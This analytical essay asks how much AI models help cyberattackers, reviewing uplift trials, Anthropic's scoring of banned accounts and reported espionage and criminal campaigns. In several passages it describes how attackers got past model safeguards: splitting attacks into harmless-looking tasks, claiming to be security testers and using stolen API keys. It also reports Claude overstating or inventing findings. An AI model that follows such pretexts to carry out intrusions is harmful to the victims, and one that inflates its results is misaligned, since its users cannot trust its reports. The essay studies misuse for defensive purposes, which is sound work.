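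METR doesn't consider these figures a reliable measure of the current effect and thinks the true speedup could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. According to a summary by Dubach, 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Randomization can balance only the people and tasks that enter a trial. If those with the most to gain stay out, the trial can underestimate uplift for much the same reason that a misuse report can.

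Programmers are a reasonable stand-in for a skilled criminal who maintains malware or a phishing site, since both work on code they know well and can test. The programmers' modest gains also fit what experienced members of criminal forums said about saving time on routine code. But programmers are a poor stand-in for someone breaking into an unfamiliar network, who can't practice on the real target and may alert a defender with a single mistake.

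### Volunteers, old models and passive targets

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience running uplift trials. The trials these researchers discussed had a median of 110 participants. They had mostly recruited people who were easy to reach, through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches. Paskov and colleagues point out that results from such people may not apply to the population a decision concerns.

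Trials with volunteers who work a fixed number of paid hours could understate or overstate how much AI helps a real criminal. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, which would increase the uplift, or hire an expert, which would leave less for AI to add. Hong and colleagues blocked email and forum posting to isolate the effect of AI, but real groups can ask other people for help. Records of banned accounts do cover real misusers, but those people were not randomly assigned to use AI.

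New models are also released while a trial is running. Participants in the biology laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last weeks, and Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through theirs. Researchers who add new models measure the effect of a mixture of old and new ones, but keeping only the old models means studying ones that fewer people still use.

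The results go out of date quickly either way. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the research firm Lyptus, which measured AI hacking ability by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. RAND tested models from August 2025 and published its trial at the end of May 2026. At the rate Lyptus found, the length of task the best models could handle would have tripled in between.

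Comparison groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their comparison group to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Published trials are a selected sample too. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed did not expect to publish three of their 16 trials, because of security or commercial concerns. Outsiders cannot check whether the trials with the most alarming results are the most likely to stay unpublished, but if they are, the published trials will make uplift look smaller than it is.

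The targets in hacking trials are usually passive. A capture-the-flag system doesn't detect an intruder, cut off access or install a fix during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues expect agents to solve nearly all such exercises soon, and recommend tests with active defenders, who may have AI of their own. These tests cost far more to run, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. An agent that needs less than an hour against a passive target might fail against a competent security team, and the judgment of the person using it might then matter again.

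## Does skill predict risk among banned accounts?

Controlled trials mostly leave out skilled attackers, but banned accounts belong to real misusers, some of them skilled. If skilled and unskilled misusers got about as much out of the same model, that would be evidence against the weak-actor explanation. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues published the one large attempt at such a comparison. For each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, they rated the user's skill and how worrying the use of Claude was. They found only a weak link between the two.

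### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators' own work. For each account with enough detail, the team wrote a summary of the activity and matched the actions in it to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalog of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each account then got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

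| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to do the harm requested, and access through an agent or a direct software connection |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential damage attributable to the AI, as classifiers and investigators judge it |

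Claude itself graded technical skill, using the account's prompts and tool use.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplication would give zero, but Anthropic would still want to know about the exploit. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

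### A weak correlation and a rising score

Technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that high is very unlikely to arise by chance among 832 accounts, so skill does predict risk in this group, but only weakly. If both measures followed bell curves, the more skilled of two randomly chosen accounts would score higher on the rest about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

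The number of techniques an account used predicted risk equally poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. An espionage campaign from November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts.

The best marker of a high score was the stage of an attack at which people used Claude. Most used it to prepare, and 560 of the 832 used it to work on malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one machine to others inside a compromised network), and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

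The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher also rose during the year, from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Claude's work on finding user accounts inside a victim's network increased by 8.9%, while its work on phishing fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues concluded that what separates dangerous actors from others is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how well they set up a model to carry out the stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) offers a similar interpretation and adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. On this view, AI now does technical work that used to require a skilled person.

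Like the case of the British ransomware seller, that would count against both explanations of the mundane cases.

The technique counts are weaker evidence for this than they look. A technique counts toward an account when the user seeks Claude's help with it, even if the user never carries it out against a victim. One malware program can also involve several techniques, such as hiding its code, disabling security software and collecting files, so sixteen techniques may mean one ambitious program rather than a broad attack. And "no longer" implies a change over time, but the accounts date only from March 2025, when capable models were already available.

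### Concern is not uplift

Guru and colleagues also say that the actors who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones. Their score can't establish that, because it doesn't compare what people did with Claude to what they would have done without it.

A correlation of 0.28 between skill and concern is compatible with uplift that rises with skill, falls with it or doesn't depend on it, because an account that gained less from Claude can still score higher on concern. In a hypothetical example, an experienced hacker asks Claude to list the users on a hacked server, which the hacker could have done by hand in minutes. A beginner gets Claude to write some ordinary malware, the first the beginner has ever got to work. The hacker would probably score higher, because live activity in a victim's network is more alarming, but the beginner gained far more.

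The impact part of the score comes closest to measuring uplift, since it covers damage attributable to the AI. But it includes potential damage, and the reported correlation uses the whole score, which also includes intent and efforts to avoid detection.

Guru and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the skill rating. When they removed it from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). But skill is one of four ingredients in a part of the score worth 35 points, so removing it could hardly change the ranking much, however strongly skill affects what people can do with a model.

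The finding about lateral movement may also result partly from the scoring method. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives the highest risk weight to lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting hidden access points on web servers. If that means accounts get extra points for these activities, the scoring rule itself would give high scores to accounts that used them.

### Can anyone judge skill from work that AI helped with?

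A banned account shows only what the person did with AI's help, not what they could do before. Claude graded skill on the expertise the work required, the operator's skill, how customized the tools were and how deep the capabilities went. Most of these criteria describe the work, and Claude may have done much of it, so a beginner with a good coding agent could get a high rating for the agent's skill.

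Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) shows that such judgments can be badly wrong. VoidLink, a malware framework for cloud systems, at first looked to the security company's analysts like the work of an advanced group. Leaked planning documents described three development teams and more than 30 weeks of work. The analysts then noticed that the malware was growing much faster than the schedule allowed. The framework was working within about a week and ran to more than 88,000 lines of code. An AI model had written the plan, and one person had probably directed the whole project.

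Check Point learned this only because the developer had left files exposed on a server. The analysts still consider the developer capable, so they mainly misjudged how many people were involved and how long the work took. Anthropic was in a better position than the analysts were at first because it could see the prompts as well as the product, though a prompt can also contain text that another model wrote.

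If the skill ratings contain random error, the true correlation is higher than the measured 0.28. For example, if random error accounts for half the variation in the ratings, the standard correction divides 0.28 by the square root of 0.5, which gives about 0.40. But the errors may not be random. Anything that makes an account's work look more advanced could raise both its skill rating and its impact score, which would inflate the measured correlation. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without an independent measure of skill, such as an attacker's record from before AI.

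Another Anthropic study from the same month, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that expertise mattered considerably in ordinary use. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise from signals such as how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

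When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of users at other skill levels. Most of the benefit came from basic competence, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. Knowledge of the problem mattered more than knowledge of programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

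This fits the idea that an unskilled user gets less out of the same model. It is also compatible with the weak correlation among banned accounts, because the coding study measured whether people achieved their goal, while the risk score measures how worrying the goal and methods were. A novice who fails to build ransomware can still be a serious concern. The coding study doesn't measure uplift either, since experts would also succeed more often without Claude. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who writes clearly might look better on both.

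### What if the caught attackers are too much alike?

A correlation can also be low because the people in the sample differ too little. Suppose a university admits only applicants with top scores on an entrance test. Those students' scores are all close together, so they say little about who will get good grades, even if the test would have separated strong applicants from weak ones in the full pool. Statisticians call this range restriction. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range*, describe the usual correction, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike presented in 1949. Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

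R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, s is the standard deviation of skill in that group (a measure of how much it varies), S is the standard deviation among everyone, and R is the estimated correlation among everyone.

Misusers who were caught may well vary less in skill than misusers in general, because the best attackers avoid monitored services or hide better. Suppose skill varies twice as much among all misusers as among the 832. Then R = 0.56/√1.235, or about 0.50. The factor of two is hypothetical, since nobody has measured how skilled the uncaught misusers are. Other factors give other answers:

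| Spread of skill among all misusers, relative to the 832 | Corrected correlation | How often the more skilled of two misusers has the higher remaining score |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.14 | 55% |
| The same | 0.28 | 59% |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.40 | 63% |
| Twice as large | 0.50 | 67% |
| Three times as large | 0.66 | 73% |

The 832 accounts could also vary more in skill than misusers in general, as in the top row. This could happen if automated filters catch beginners and investigators look for experts, which would overrepresent both extremes.

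Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* gives the formula's requirements. Risk has to rise with skill in a straight line, with the same scatter at every level of skill, and selection has to depend on skill alone. The last condition almost certainly fails here. Anthropic was looking for dangerous behavior, so if two people were equally skilled, the one who behaved more dangerously was probably more likely to end up in the sample.

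When selection depends on both skill and risk, the correlation in the sample can be too low or too high. Here is an example with 400 invented misusers, in which skill and risk correlate at 0.50:

| Type of misuser | Total | Caught if skilled attackers hide well | Caught if investigators focus on skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, lower risk | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Unskilled, higher risk | 50 | 30 | 10 |
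| Skilled, lower risk | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Skilled, higher risk | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Correlation between skill and risk | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the first scenario, the company catches 60% of the dangerous beginners and 20% of everyone else, and the correlation falls by half. In the second, filters catch 60% of the low-risk beginners, investigators catch 60% of the dangerous experts, and the company catches 20% of the rest, which makes skill look far more important than it is. The corrected figure of 0.50 shows that the actual relationship could be strong even when the observed one is weak, but it is no better than the original 0.28 as an estimate for all misusers.

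### Why did the scores rise?

The accounts Anthropic caught and analyzed scored higher in the second half of the year, and the rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be due to chance. If the two halves had similar numbers of accounts, chance would explain a difference of about seven percentage points at most, and the actual difference was 23.

Most of that increase was from low risk to medium. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon, analyzed an earlier version of the same data, which had 793 accounts and covered one month less. Fewer than 1% of those accounts, or at most seven, were rated high or critical risk. Statements about what distinguishes the riskiest attackers therefore rest on a handful of cases.

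Better detection could have produced the increase without any change in how people misused Claude. The number of medium-or-higher-risk accounts per low-risk account rose from about 0.5 in the first half of the year to about 1.3 in the second. For detection alone to explain this, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account would have had to rise by a factor of about 2.5 relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, for example from 4% to 10% while the chance for low-risk accounts stayed the same. That would be a big improvement, but not an absurd one. Anthropic was already building new detection systems by August 2025, near the middle of the study period. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed.

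The scoring could have added to the effect. According to Verizon, Anthropic's risk rating depends partly on how many times its detectors flagged an account. An attacker who behaved the same way all year could then have scored higher in the second half just because the company had more detectors running. The score also depends on what the model can do, and the models improved over the year.

Guru and colleagues think the attackers' behavior changed too. The shift from phishing toward work inside networks supports this, because it shows up in the techniques and not only in the score. They report that people with low and middling skills were increasingly using Claude in live operations, not just to prepare. But the shift was modest, since the typical account still used 16 techniques and preparation still dominated. Better detection of live intrusions would also have produced some of the same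 shift. Comparing accounts that Anthropic caught by the same method in both halves would help separate changes in behavior from changes in detection.

Verizon's breach records offer a partial check from outside Anthropic's platform. Among the techniques for breaking into networks that people asked Claude to help with, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting software flaws. Phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years, and Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organizations more successful. The share of breaches that involved exploiting software flaws rose from 18% to 32% in a year. Neither trend is strong evidence about AI's effect, because the records don't show which attackers used AI, and the number of attacks can grow while a technique's share stays the same.

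Verizon also compared the techniques in Anthropic's data with MITRE's list of known malicious software. The typical technique had 55 known programs that could perform it, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one such program or none. So the banned users were mostly getting help with familiar methods. However, a catalog of known techniques would miss a completely new one, and a familiar method may still have been new to the person using it.

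A single provider's data may also become less complete over time. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) expect tighter safeguards to push some attackers toward models they run themselves. They work for Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting network intruders, so the prediction suits their business.

Few of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used Claude to attack cloud infrastructure or the directory systems that control who can log in to a company's network, though both are standard parts of serious attacks. The data can't show whether this is because Claude wasn't capable enough, Claude refused, attackers already had good tools, or they used AI in ways Anthropic couldn't see.

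## What changed when AI agents and stronger actors appeared in the reports?

The two explanations for the mundane cases of 2024 and 2025 lead to different predictions about later cases. If the early attackers were weak, a capable group should get much more out of similar models. If the models were weak, better models should help weak attackers too. From late 2025, AI companies began to report more capable groups and more capable tools, often in the same case, so the later cases are relevant to both predictions, but the effects of better attackers and better tools are hard to separate.

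### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

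The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Claude then scouted networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

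Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If people would otherwise have done exactly the same work, the same staff could now run five to ten times as many attacks. But the real saving in labor could have been much smaller. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace and volume of activity, and an agent may take hundreds of steps to do what an expert does in ten. The operators also had to check Claude's findings, because it frequently overstated them and occasionally made them up, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as critical discoveries.

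Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins by the state group. The criminal who used Claude Code earlier that year stole data from more organizations, at least 17, though the state group's targets were probably better defended.

Still, the GTG-1002 campaign is roughly what the weak-actor explanation predicts. The Chinese-speaking phishing operators in OpenAI's October 2025 report used a leading model to polish their emails. At about the same time, GTG-1002 used another leading model to carry out most of an attack. So the phishing operators' modest gains were probably not the most an attacker could get from AI in 2025.

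Some of the difference may come from the tools, since an agent can carry out steps that a chatbot can only suggest. GTG-1002's advantage also seems to have been in software engineering more than in hacking. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and its custom work went into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professional, and thinks the group passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins. But Anthropic didn't link it to an established group, so there is no known record of what it could do without AI.

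Some outsiders doubted the account. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's announcement in his blog post *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), and readers commenting on the post relayed complaints about "marketing hype". They also discussed a critique by a blogger called djnn, who wanted "artefacts" that defenders could use to look for the attack in their own networks. Anthropic's report included no such traces. One reader pointed out that the group had mostly used freely available tools, and asked whether defenders needed the traces or just a sense of the attack's speed and scale. That is a fair question about defense, but the lack of traces still left outsiders with little to check.

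The estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work is the hardest part of the report to verify, because only Anthropic has the logs. The report is more credible because it stresses that Claude made things up and that few of the attacks succeeded, which a company trying to advertise its model would be unlikely to do.

### Four attackers of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the hacking cases involve people with very different backgrounds.

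| Attacker | Evidence of skill before AI | What AI did | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-aligned espionage operator | Links to an established state group | Helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data | More than 20 organizations targeted, email taken from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Computing courses, an internship at a security company | Searched for software flaws around the clock, scouted networks | About 50 organizations targeted, bulk student data stolen from one |
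| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | The collective's record of large data thefts | Explored networks, wrote and ran scripts | Data on about 200 customers of a single software provider, among other thefts |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Almost none published | Helped write an exploit, ran agents, built a search engine for stolen data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

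The Russian-aligned operator has the best-documented background. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described one of the operator's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware, and kept modifying the malware until the products no longer did. Skilled teams could already do this by hand, so the gain was in speed, and Anthropic doesn't say how large it was.

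CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's count also includes organizations that the operator only scouted or planned to attack. The confirmed thefts were still serious and included more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

CyberScoop also attributes the Chinese operation to two undergraduates, whereas Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking, so the group were not complete beginners. The group's AI agents examined the software in security and network products, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One such process found more than a dozen possible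 zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a month. Some of these may not have been real, since Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002, but the group did confirm several new flaws in a major security product in its own lab.

ShinyHunters is known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it, so only what AI added to its affiliates' existing abilities counts as uplift. Still, one affiliate worked strikingly fast, copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies' cloud accounts, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic thinks the operators often didn't understand the networks they were stealing from. One operator also carelessly exposed their own server's address and several of their own passwords and access tokens.

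Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat. Claude helped this person develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and set up a service where anyone could look up a political movement's supporters by name. But Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand. The hacktivist built a custom scanner to find exposed access keys, which could mean they were already a good programmer or that Claude wrote it.

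Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, better models are now helping people with less skill, as the weak-AI explanation predicted.

These cases support that conclusion less than they seem to. Anthropic now defines uplift as the harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. That is the right comparison, but the estimate of what attackers needed a year earlier is a judgment rather than a measurement. None of the four was clearly a beginner. Their results also didn't rise with apparent skill, since the lone hacktivist got into a third of the targets. Perhaps AI had made skill unimportant, or perhaps all four had the basic competence that brought most of the benefit in Anthropic's study of ordinary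 Claude Code sessions. Political parties and small websites may also be easier to break into than defense ministries.

### Google saw a slower change

Google's threat analysts took longer to move away from their January 2025 conclusion that attackers were gaining productivity but not new capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and begun using malware that queries a language model while it runs. Google listed four examples. It had seen two in real operations and considered the other two experimental.

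One of those in real use came from APT28, also called Fancy Bear. In early 2024, Microsoft had seen largely the same group ask AI for help with simple scripts. By June 2025, the group was attacking Ukrainian targets with malware that had an open-weight model write its commands. The technique was new, but this capable group may have gained very little from it, because the commands only collected information about the computer and copied documents, which ordinary malware can do with prewritten commands.

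In the same report, Google described a suspected Chinese attacker who used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, including on cloud systems the attacker didn't know well. Google still classed this as productivity. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that state hackers had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because an attack that uses familiar tools much faster may not count as a breakthrough, and Google was describing what it had observed itself.

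Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI, a use that is harder to call productivity. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale to get around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although they would still have needed valid passwords. Google may have stopped them before they could. It didn't think they had used Gemini, and inferred AI's role from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Chat logs can't provide this kind of off-platform evidence, but a program's style is an imperfect guide to who wrote it and can't show how long the criminals would have needed without AI. In the same report, Google said that attackers still used language models most often for research and troubleshooting.

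Google's September 2026 report described one criminal who set up and launched a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the criminal gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. AI agents then scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors, and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials. Google considered the speed and the agents' independence significant, not the techniques. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that larger, better-resourced groups usually operate at this scale.

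A Chinese espionage group in the same report had less success. It tried to build an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next, but never got past the attempt. If more skilled attackers reliably got more out of AI, the group should have done better than the lone criminal. But it may have been attempting something harder, and Google may have seen only part of its work. At that point, Google had not seen any attacker fully automate both finding and exploiting zero-days against real targets.

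By late October, Google was advising defenders on what Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) called "highly-automated intrusions". In November, Google reported that a system of agents had exploited flaws in real attacks without human input. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) specifies that fixes for these flaws were already available. The victims had presumably not installed them, so the attacks depended on speed rather than on finding unknown flaws.

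*Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) also reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier. If such cases arose independently at eight a month, a month with more than 20 would occur about once in 10,000 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless Google singled out an exceptional month. But the increase is only weak evidence about what AI contributed, because the count includes attackers who didn't use AI and defenders may have got better at noticing zero-days.

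### Propaganda still reaches few people

The companies continued to describe modest gains in propaganda. Google reported no breakthroughs in this area in February or May 2026. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, and most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

In one of them, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them. Few real people seem to have responded, but Anthropic shut the operation down early, and it might have found an audience with more time. The operations that reached the most real people had state media distributing their content, for instance through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

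The agency's main problem was finding readers, which neither weak models nor weak actors explain well. It was a professional business with a current model, and it produced far more text than a small staff could have written. AI is good at producing text, but finding readers for it is a later step.

OpenAI's 2026 reports also include propaganda in which AI played only a part, such as the Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank. Attackers usually use more than one platform, so any one company's conclusion, whether modest or alarming, may be based on only part of what the attackers did.

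### Models, tools and attackers changed together

In the real cases, the attackers, the model and the software around the model all changed. An ideal test would give the same attackers a better model, or give the same model to better attackers.

| | Chatbots of 2024 and early 2025 | Agents of mid-2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State groups | Research, translation, simple scripts | Campaigns in which AI did much of the hands-on work |
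| Criminals and activists with some skill | Debugging, phishing text | Thefts from many organizations by one person or a few |
| Beginners | Malware they apparently couldn't have written alone | No clear hacking case |

The comparison for state groups is the most informative because well-known groups were already in the early reports, so the later results can't be due only to stronger actors appearing. Better tools must account for much of the difference, unless the early accounts belonged to junior staff and the later ones to the groups' best people, which is possible.

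Anthropic gave the technology much of the credit for the espionage campaign. Its announcement, which Schneier quoted, said the campaign had relied on the models' general intelligence, their ability to act as agents and their access to software tools, all of which had been missing or much less developed a year before. RAND's retest also suggests that the technology mattered, because agents solved hacking challenges that almost none of RAND's participants had solved.

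The gap in the table for beginners matters because beginners are the best test of whether better models help weak attackers. The North Korean workers who held programming jobs with Claude's help come close to filling it, but holding a job is different from breaking into a network. Beginners could soon fill the gap by using ready-made systems for running agents. Anthropic found that several groups had used publicly available ones, which do much of the engineering that GTG-1002 had to do itself.

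### The published cases are now the striking ones

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That makes them hard to compare with the ordinary cases of 2024. Suppose a company finds 1,000 cases of misuse every year, of which 20 are serious. If it publishes ten at random one year and the ten worst the next, readers will probably see no serious cases the first year and only serious ones the second, even though attackers haven't changed. Anthropic also analyzed 832 banned accounts, which it selected for detail rather than drama, and most of those still used Claude to prepare attacks.

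Agents also change which attackers a company is likely to notice. At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, several per second, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection. A skilled hacker who asks a chatbot two good questions a week is much harder to spot. Companies may therefore catch a larger share of the attackers who rely heavily on agents, and miss many who use AI only occasionally.

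Other attackers have hidden their heavy use of AI. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to an AI account, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. ITPro reports that a Chinese group ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into, as part of a campaign against American medical facilities.

None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may not have had access, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The cases therefore show what attackers achieved with weaker models. At least one criminal apparently thought a better model was worth a lot of effort. This Russian-speaking attacker attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more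 than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none of them worked.

### What do these cases refute?

These cases refute the general claim that current AI gives attackers little uplift. A few attackers who gain a lot are enough to disprove it, so it doesn't matter here that Anthropic picked unusual cases. Nobody measured what these attackers would have done without AI, but it is hard to believe that one person could have explored and stolen from dozens of unfamiliar networks nearly as fast by hand. Ordinary scripts are fast too, but they don't adapt when a network differs from the one they were written for. The conclusion also doesn't rest entirely on Anthropic's word, because Google, a competitor, has evidence that comes partly from investigating break-ins at victims' organizations.

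The gains were mostly in speed and scale. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. Most of them could therefore have been labeled "no novel capability," which would have left out the speed and scale that made them dangerous. We can't tell from these cases how common such gains are or how much a typical attacker benefits.

The 2025 reports are much weaker evidence about 2024, because a group that ran a campaign with 2025 agents might not have been able to do anything similar with the chatbots of the year before. The companies reported no autonomous campaigns from 2024. Such campaigns would have been conspicuous on a monitored service, so if skilled groups had been running many of them, at least one would probably have become public. The absence of such reports supports the weak-AI explanation for autonomous attacks, though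 it is also possible that nobody had tried hard enough to build the necessary software.

APT28's malware comes closest to a direct test of how much a 2024 model could help a capable group. The malware used a model that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had released late that year, and got only a few simple commands from it. But APT28 had asked for nothing more, and the model was small and much less capable than the best ones available. A skilled hacker might still have got valuable help in 2024 by asking a leading chatbot about a hard problem in malware or an unfamiliar network, and that help would not have left an autonomous campaign for anyone to find.

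## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

In the later cases, attackers and models improved together. Several research designs could help to separate their effects.

| Design | If the AI was weak | If the actors were weak | What could mislead | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a group before and after it adopts a model | Little change, even for skilled groups | Large gains for skilled groups | New staff, bought tools, easier targets | Only in single cases |
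| Compare results before and after a model release, withdrawal or change in safeguards | A better model helps at every skill level | Skilled attackers gain or lose the most | Attackers switch models, too few cases | Only in single cases |
| Examine evidence from victims and attackers' machines | Skilled groups used AI for little that mattered | Skilled groups got serious help that AI companies missed | Careful groups leave few traces | Yes, but with few skilled attackers |
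| Count attacks across a country | Attacks rise as models improve | Attacks rise as skilled groups adopt AI | Better detection, new software flaws | Yes, but without the attackers' skill or model |
| Run a randomized trial | Small gains at every skill level | Larger gains for skilled people | Volunteers, undefended targets | Yes, but mostly without skilled attackers |

These designs suit hacking better than biology. There are too few biological attacks to follow or count, so most of the evidence on biology has to come from trials.

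### The same attackers before and after

A before-and-after study needs a record of a group's skill from before it used AI. The group's later work is a poor substitute because the model may have done much of it, as the analysts of VoidLink discovered. Security companies have tracked some groups for a decade or more, and know roughly how many organizations they broke into, how long the break-ins took and what mistakes they made.

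Suppose a skilled group breaks into four organizations a month, then adopts a model and breaks into ten. A similar group that shows no sign of using AI goes from four to six over the same period, perhaps because of a new flaw in some popular software. The comparison gives a better estimate than the raw increase:

effect of AI = (change with AI) − (change without AI) = 6 − 2 = 4 break-ins a month

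Researchers would then repeat the calculation for unskilled groups. If those groups went from one break-in a month to two with AI, and from one to 1.5 without it, the effect of AI would be only half a break-in a month. The weak-actor explanation predicts this kind of gap between skilled and unskilled groups using the same model. If the skilled group had gained almost nothing from a 2024 model, the weak-AI explanation would be more likely.

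The estimate is only as reliable as the comparison group, because ambitious groups may adopt AI first and would have improved anyway. It can also be hard to tell whether the same group is behind earlier and later attacks. According to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), many attackers now rent malware or share tools, which obscures who is behind an intrusion. An apparent gain from AI might also come from tools the group bought.

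The bigger obstacle is that no single company has all the data. An AI company knows when an account became active, while a security company knows what the group behind it was doing two years earlier.

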